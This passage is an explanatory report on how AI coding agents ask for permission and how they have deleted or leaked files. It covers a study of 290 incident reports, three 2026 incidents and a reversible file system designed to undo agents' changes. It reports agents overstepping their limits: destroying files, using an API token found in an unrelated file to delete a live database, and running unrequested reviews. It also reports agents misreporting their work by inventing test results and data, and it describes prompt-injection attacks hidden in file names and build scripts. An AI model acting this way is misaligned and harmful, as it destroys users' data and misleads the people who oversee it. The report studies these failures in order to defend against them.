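Following people's stated wishes more closely did not always make them safer. For most people, their descriptions of themselves made the model stricter. But on clearly unnecessary requests, the share of decisions that allowed something the person had refused rose from 4.4% to 8.8% with Mistral Medium 3, one of the two models tested this way. Some people had described themselves as happy to share almost anything, then refused particular requests.

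### Choices for consumer assistants

Commercial assistants offer little between constant permission prompts and letting a model decide. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including the ChatGPT and Claude chatbots and Claude Cowork, a desktop agent. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, users had to approve every action covered by a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to give approval in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser, they could not set permissions for the browser. When a model reviewed actions, users had little insight into its decisions or control over them.

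Yan's experiment suggests that adding a menu of "allow", "ask" and "never" would not be enough. "Ask" protects a person only if they later refuse the right requests, so it is less cautious than it looks. Yan proposes showing people, while they choose, which actions would require their approval later. After several similar decisions, an assistant could also offer a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to a particular friend but still asking about new recipients. Requiring the person to confirm the rule is safer than letting the assistant infer it, though someone who approves prompts by habit may also confirm rules by habit.

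A company could not tell from participants' impressions whether such a design worked. People in all three of Yan's groups reported feeling in control, and their ratings did not differ reliably, even though the rules group had allowed the most overreach.

The prediction study supports automating decisions about data that people share consistently, such as hobbies or fitness goals, while leaving decisions about payment details and identity documents to the person. It covered only data sharing, so it does not support letting an assistant predict whether someone wants to buy a lounge pass or delete a file.

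A product could also require more certainty to allow a request than to refuse one. In one setting that Groschupp and colleagues describe, their model decided 64% of requests and never allowed anything the person had refused. Their figures imply that almost all of these decisions were refusals. The model left the other requests to the person, who would have allowed about 30% of the requests it refused.

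## Deleted and leaked files, and a file system that can undo changes

With a permission prompt, users must judge a command before they can see what it does. A tool could instead run the command, keep its changes reversible and let the user judge the result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system (the part of an operating system that stores and finds files) that works this way. To learn what it needed to prevent, they first studied 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so.

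### What the 290 reports describe

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Users filed 205 of them as issues on GitHub, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. They cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

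The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents, where an agent had done confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, where somebody had demonstrated an attack. The other 83 described weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define their labels for damage and causes. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions. They do not report how often the agent's labels matched their own, so small differences between categories mean little.

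In 44% of the 207 incidents and exploits, the agent wrongly changed files, for example by replacing working code with placeholders. It deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of cases. In most of the other cases, the harm occurred where a sandbox like Codex's allows changes, so the sandbox would not have prevented it.

Full recovery was impossible in 40% of cases with a known outcome. Users lost everything affected in 23% of cases and part of it in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, such as restoring a backup, and 31% were easy to undo, often with Git.

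In 83% of cases, the user noticed the harm immediately, and in 10%, only later. In the remaining 8%, the user never found out. Those cases usually involved the silent theft of passwords or keys, and security researchers reported them. The agent's messages were a poor warning. When its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened 68% of the time and gave a false account 11% of the time, for example by inventing test results.

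### Causes that overlap

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports.

| Source of the problem | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | It chose a wrong action (130), did not follow an instruction (56) or followed an attacker's instructions (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Its controls failed (147) or its fixed rules did not suit the task (130) |
| User review | 105 | The user had approved actions automatically (80) or the prompt said too little to judge (31) |

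The totals add up to more than 290 because one report can have several causes, so they do not show how much each cause contributed to the losses. For example, a model might issue a command to delete the wrong folder, the harness's filter might not recognise the command as a deletion, and the user might have turned prompts off. A report of this incident counts in all three rows, although fixing any one of them might have saved the folder.

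In most of the failures of user review, the user never reviewed the action. In 80 reports, the user had set the tool to proceed without asking, so a clearer prompt would have helped only if it had persuaded them to leave prompts on. According to Zhong and colleagues, users turn prompts off because a session can produce hundreds of them. Better information could have helped more directly in the 31 reports of uninformative prompts, but it would have done little for a user in another report, who repeatedly approved `rm -rf` commands on configuration files without reading them.

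The harness total includes complaints about too much protection as well as too little. Some Codex users chose "Allow every time" for file edits but kept getting prompts. Strict rules can also lead to damage when users turn them off. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### What a command's text leaves out

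Zhong and colleagues use `python3 setup.py` as an example of a prompt that looks routine but gives the user too little information to judge it. The command runs whatever is in `setup.py`, a file that many projects have and that usually prepares the software for use. The prompt would be the same whether the file created a few folders or sent the user's files to a stranger.

In an attack demonstrated on Copilot, instructions hidden in a file's name led the agent to run a malicious `setup.py`, which sent system files to the attacker's server. To judge whether the command was safe, the user would have had to read the script and any other files it loaded. Even that might not be enough, because a script can download more code after it starts.

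Sometimes the user lacks information about the computer rather than the program. In another report, Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, copied a folder of legal documents and then deleted the originals. This is a normal way to move files, but the documents' contents were in iCloud, Apple's online storage, and the files on the computer were empty placeholders. The agent copied only the placeholders, and the deletion destroyed 110 documents. A user who fully understood both commands could still have approved them if they didn't know the files were placeholders.

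A prompt can also leave out part of the command itself. One Codex user reported that the prompt showed only the first of several commands joined by `&&`, which runs them one after another.

Other commands are visibly dangerous. Willison (2025) reproduces one that deleted most of a Mac user's files: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are ordinary project folders, but the last, `~/`, is the user's whole home directory. A person who read the whole command and knew what `~/` meant would have had enough information to refuse it.

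### Why the reports give no rate of harm

Public reports can't be used to calculate how often agents damage files, because they give neither the number of sessions in which an agent could have done so nor the number in which it did. Coding agents have millions of users, and nobody knows how many of them lost a file without reporting it.

The reports are also not a representative sample. A person who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to write about it, so the 40% that users could not fully recover may overstate how often damage is permanent. Silent leaks are undercounted, because victims who never notice a leak cannot report it. Successful refusals are probably mostly missing too, although the collection includes one in which Copilot proposed deleting a whole folder when the user had asked it to move a file, and the permission prompt gave the user a chance to stop it.

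The reports are also an unreliable way to compare products. Claude Code has more than three times as many as Copilot, but this could reflect how many people use each tool, how they use it or where they complain. The reports can't show how much turning prompts off increases the risk, either. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of them, but according to Anthropic, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed, so the 28% may reflect how common it is to work that way.

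The collection is better suited to showing how harm happens. Three incidents that became public in 2026, after the collection closed, give more detail about what the user asked for and what the agent ran.

### 48,218 files behind folder links

A developer who analysed historical stock-options data asked Claude Code to repair his software. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. The last required a fresh copy of a test environment called a mirror.

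The old mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another location, in this case back to the developer's working files. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that the project's own script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a script to clear it out. The new script was supposed to leave linked folders alone, but it protected only the top-level junctions. It followed the deeper ones and deleted the files they led to.

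The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. About 7,300 of them belonged to the old mirror, and the other 48,218 were working files. The script also destroyed Git's stored copies of the project, so Git could still list thousands of file names but not restore their contents. The developer had no recent copy on GitHub or a similar service. The agent then wrote to him, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

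Both articles rely on a Reddit post that the developer later deleted, and nobody appears to have checked his account independently. It is plausible, though, because Zhong and colleagues' collection contains an earlier report that Claude Code followed Windows junctions while removing old working copies of a project and deleted folders from the user's Windows profile.

Neither article mentions a permission prompt or the permission mode. If a prompt did appear, it might have shown only the command that started the cleanup script. The script deleted files but tried to spare linked folders, which could have reassured the developer if they had read it. To find the mistake, the developer would have had to know that some junctions lay deeper in the mirror and notice that the script did not protect them. A list of the files to be deleted, with their real locations, would have made the mistake much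 easier to see.

### A home directory deleted during a safety test

Agents had been filling the temporary folder, `/tmp`, on Sebastien Guillemot's computer. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) describes asking Anthropic's model Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of that folder, with the system clearing each part after use. Fable wrote a script to detect which agents were still running. When he told it that the script seemed too complicated, Fable started an unrequested critical review of its own design.

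During the review, Anthropic's safety system switched the session to Claude Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 warned that a link inside `/tmp` could make the cleanup delete files elsewhere. It wrote a deletion script meant to work only inside `/tmp`, then tested it on Guillemot's home directory.

The accounts differ on how the test failed. Guillemot wrote that the safeguard did not work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the safeguard identified the home directory as dangerous, but that the test then deleted the directory during cleanup. The test and the cleanup used the same variable, a name that stands for a value. For example, a test might set `target` to the home directory, confirm that the script does not delete it, and then delete whatever `target` refers to.

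Guillemot stopped the process too late to prevent data loss. The contents of `/tmp`, the only files he had wanted to clear, were still there. He used Codex to piece together most of his data from GitHub, session logs and other fragments on the disk.

Tom's Hardware suggests that Fable might have caught the mistake if the session had not switched models. Nobody has tested that, and Fable had already started the unrequested review.

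Guillemot does not mention a permission prompt. If a prompt had shown only the command that ran the test, the command might have looked like a sensible precaution. If the prompt had shown the whole test, he would have had to follow one variable through several lines of code. Claude Code's check for deleting the home directory may not have helped either, because it looks for commands such as `rm -rf ~`, and a script can hold the same path in a variable.

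OpenAI had encountered a similar mistake a month earlier. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had investigated a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files. Most often, the model had tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that normally refers to the home directory, to a temporary folder, and had deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened mostly when Codex had full access, without a sandbox or Auto-review. The default sandbox would normally have blocked the deletion, however the command was written.

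### A company's database deleted through a token

PocketOS makes booking and vehicle management software for car rental companies. It lost its database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The company was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, and its founder described the incident the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

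The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. To do so, it searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also let the agent delete volumes.

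The agent sent Railway a `volumeDelete` instruction using `curl`, a program for making web requests. The volume held the live database that PocketOS's customers depended on. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The most recent backup he could restore was three months old, so when customers arrived at rental companies that Saturday, the companies had no record of their bookings.

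Crane writes that Railway's API had "no confirmation step", but he does not say whether Cursor showed a permission prompt. If it did, the prompt could have been more useful than those in the other two incidents, because the command contained the word `volumeDelete`. PocketOS had not asked the agent to delete anything, which was reason enough to refuse. But the command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, and did not show that the volume held the live database. A person who shared the agent's assumption that the volume belonged to the test environment might have approved the command.

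Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken its safety rules. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a convincing explanation without any reliable record of why it acted. But it illustrates Crane's point that an agent can break written rules when nothing enforces them. A sandbox without network access would have blocked the request to Railway.

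Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab's response for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating tokens did not make clear which one to choose and made it easiest to create one with too much access.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered PocketOS's data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

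Another Railway customer had asked for help in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) after a volume disappeared on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was permanent and that the recovery period applied only to deletions made through the website.

### How YoloFS makes changes reversible

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS to let users undo an agent's changes to local files. It is a layer between the agent's commands and the computer's file system. The agent appears to be working on the real files, but its changes stay separate until the user accepts them.

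For example, if a command edits `main.c`, YoloFS copies the file and lets the command change the copy. If a command deletes `README`, YoloFS marks the file as missing so that later commands can't find it, but keeps the original on the disk. If a command renames a file, YoloFS doesn't copy it and only records that the new name refers to the old contents. A journal lists these changes in order.

After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot by marking the current place in the journal. It then shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent finds unwanted changes, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the record of the abandoned attempt so the user can still see it.

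YoloFS also controls access by path, because nobody can undo the reading of a secret. Users can allow all access to a file or folder, allow only reading, deny everything, or require approval, either for any access or only for changes. When a program attempts something that requires approval, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the program's name, the path and whether it is trying to read or write. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. The user can also save the answer as a rule for that path, which then applies to every command the agent runs.

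At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and any access that YoloFS prompted them about or blocked. They can commit the changes, which applies them to the real files, or discard them. The agent cannot commit or discard changes or answer its own access requests.

Git already lets developers compare and reverse changes, but it tracks only selected files inside a project and often ignores those that contain passwords. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete, as happened to the developer who lost 48,218 files. Under YoloFS, a command that deleted Git's history would leave the real copy in place until the user accepted the deletion.

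### A malicious build, step by step

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the system with the `cargo build` example from near the beginning, in which a tampered component's build script tries to read the user's SSH key and change the shell's settings. The agent runs the build without asking the user to approve the command. By default, YoloFS requires permission before a program uses the home directory, so when the script tries to open the key, YoloFS pauses it and prompts the user to allow or deny reading `~/.ssh/id_rsa`. A user who has asked for a build has good reason to deny access, and can do so without understanding the build script.

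The shell settings are in the home directory, so the script's attempt to change them should also prompt the user for permission. If the user allows the change, the script edits only a separate copy. The user's shell keeps loading the original settings unless the user later commits the change.

When the build ends, YoloFS reports the blocked access to the agent and lists the files that changed. In the example, the agent recognises the attack, returns to the snapshot from before the build and tries a different component. The user then reviews the remaining changes. If the agent had missed the attack, the altered settings would still be on the list.

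The outcome depends most on how the user answers the first question. If the user allows the script to read the key, perhaps because earlier requests were harmless, the script can send the key to the attacker before the review. YoloFS normally lets commands read project files without asking, so a user who keeps passwords in the project would have to set a stricter rule for them in advance.

### Hidden damage in 11 tasks

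Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents would notice damage if YoloFS showed it to them. They created 11 small projects in which a routine command also did something destructive. For example, a program meant to check code for errors deleted some of the code. The cause was sometimes in a short, readable script and sometimes in a chain of scripts or a program whose source code was unavailable.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code carried out the destructive command in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it examined the program, found the problem and asked the user. Codex asked for approval before running each command outside its sandbox, but its prompts did not mention the hidden damage, so the test cannot show whether a person would have refused.

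With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In one, a script meant to tidy the code's layout rewrote two source files and deleted two pages of documentation. The agent saw the list of changes, investigated, restored the files and then found the cause in the script. The researchers had not told it to look for destructive changes.

In the remaining three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the request. One command, meant to prepare a program for release, copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent treated as a normal part of the process. Another replaced the project's settings during installation. YoloFS kept the real files unchanged in all three tasks, so a user could still have rejected the changes. However, no users took part in the test, and a user might have found the changes as plausible as the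 agent did.

Eleven tasks are too few for a precise success rate. Even if they were a random sample of such problems, eight successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. A real build can change thousands of files, which may make the unwanted ones much harder for an agent to pick out.

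### Fewer prompts on routine tasks

The second test checked whether YoloFS interfered with ordinary work. It used 112 simple tasks, such as copying a file or deleting a folder, inside and outside the project.

| Setup | Tasks completed correctly | Interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
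| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's interactions by more than half without reducing its success. Most of the drop came from work inside the project, which no longer required approval. For work outside the project, the average number of interactions fell only from 1.1 to 0.9.

Codex needed just as few interactions, so the number of interactions alone does not favor YoloFS over a sandbox. When the Codex sandbox blocks a command, the user has to judge the command, which was up to 330 characters long in this test. With YoloFS, however, the user decides about a particular file or folder. This should be easier, but the test could not confirm it because a script answered every prompt, always allowing the action and, where possible, choosing not to be asked again.

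The count also leaves out the final review, because Zhong and colleagues counted only the times the agent could not continue without the user. Each task ran separately, so adding one review per task would have raised the YoloFS average from 0.4 to 1.4, more than Claude Code needed without a review. In practice, one review can cover a session with hundreds of commands. The comparison would then favour YoloFS, though the review would be much longer.

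YoloFS added little delay in a test that repeatedly changed and rebuilt the Linux kernel. The test took about as long as it did on the ordinary file system, plus 3.5 seconds to commit the changes.

### What YoloFS could have saved

YoloFS runs only on Linux, so it could not have protected the 48,218 files on the developer's Windows computer. A version for Windows that handled junctions correctly would probably have prevented the loss. The cleanup script would have appeared to delete the files, but the originals and Git's history would have stayed on the disk. The agent realised its mistake soon afterwards, but by then it could only tell the developer. With a snapshot, it could have reversed the deletion before telling them.

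Guillemot's home directory is an even clearer case. YoloFS should have prompted him before the test touched files there, and he could have judged a prompt about deleting his home directory more easily than a variable in a test script. Even if he had allowed it, the real files would have survived until the final review. The agent could also have returned to the snapshot from before the test, keeping the work he had asked for.

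YoloFS would have done much less for PocketOS. The database was on Railway's computers, and a file system on the user's computer cannot restore something that a remote service has deleted. YoloFS might have asked the user before letting the agent read the file containing the token, but only if the file was in a location that required permission. Crane says the file was unrelated to the task but doesn't say where it was. If it was inside the project, YoloFS would normally have let the agent read it. Once the agent had the token, only Railway could have made the deletion reversible.

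Leaks also cannot be undone. The owner of a stolen key can replace it, but cannot reverse what the attacker has already done with it. YoloFS therefore still depends on someone refusing access to secrets in time, and here too, repeated questions may make that person less attentive.

### When the final review becomes careless

With YoloFS, the user judges changes to local files once, after they happen, instead of making many predictions about them. This can help in the earlier disk-space example because the review, unlike the command, lists the files by name, so the user can recognise the tax documents without knowing how `find` works.

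The user still has to read the list, and the documents might be among hundreds of old installers. YoloFS keeps the originals until the commit, so the deletion frees no disk space before then, which gives the user a reason to hurry. In the Linux kernel test, the final commit contained more than 100,000 files, too many for anyone to check one by one. A review tool could group routine build files and put deletions or changes outside the project first, but it would only help if it correctly identified which changes mattered.

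Even a user who recognises a file name may have to read the file's new contents to find a problem. If the user asked the agent to correct a report, the review should show the report as changed whether the agent fixed it or filled it with invented figures. One user in Zhong and colleagues' collection reported that Claude claimed to have fixed all 15 errors in a document but had made up data.

Rejecting changes at a late review can also be harder than refusing a command at an early prompt, because the agent may have done an hour of useful work that would be lost if the user discarded everything. Snapshots help the agent undo a command soon after it runs, but if it misses a mistake and builds on the result, the good changes are harder to separate from the bad. Nobody has yet tested whether people reject unwanted changes at a review more often than they refuse dangerous commands at a prompt.

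A delay before permanent deletion, such as Railway's, gives people time to discover a mistake from its consequences rather than by reading a list. PocketOS noticed at once that its database was gone. The delay would help less with files that nobody opens for a month, which may well include tax documents.

An ordinary backup can keep that file for longer, if the agent cannot delete the backup too. None of the three users had a recent backup they could restore themselves. The developer with the linked folders had no current copy elsewhere, Guillemot had no daily backup, and PocketOS's recent backups seemed to disappear with its database. A daily copy in a separate account would have limited each loss to about a day's work, even if somebody had approved every command without reading it.
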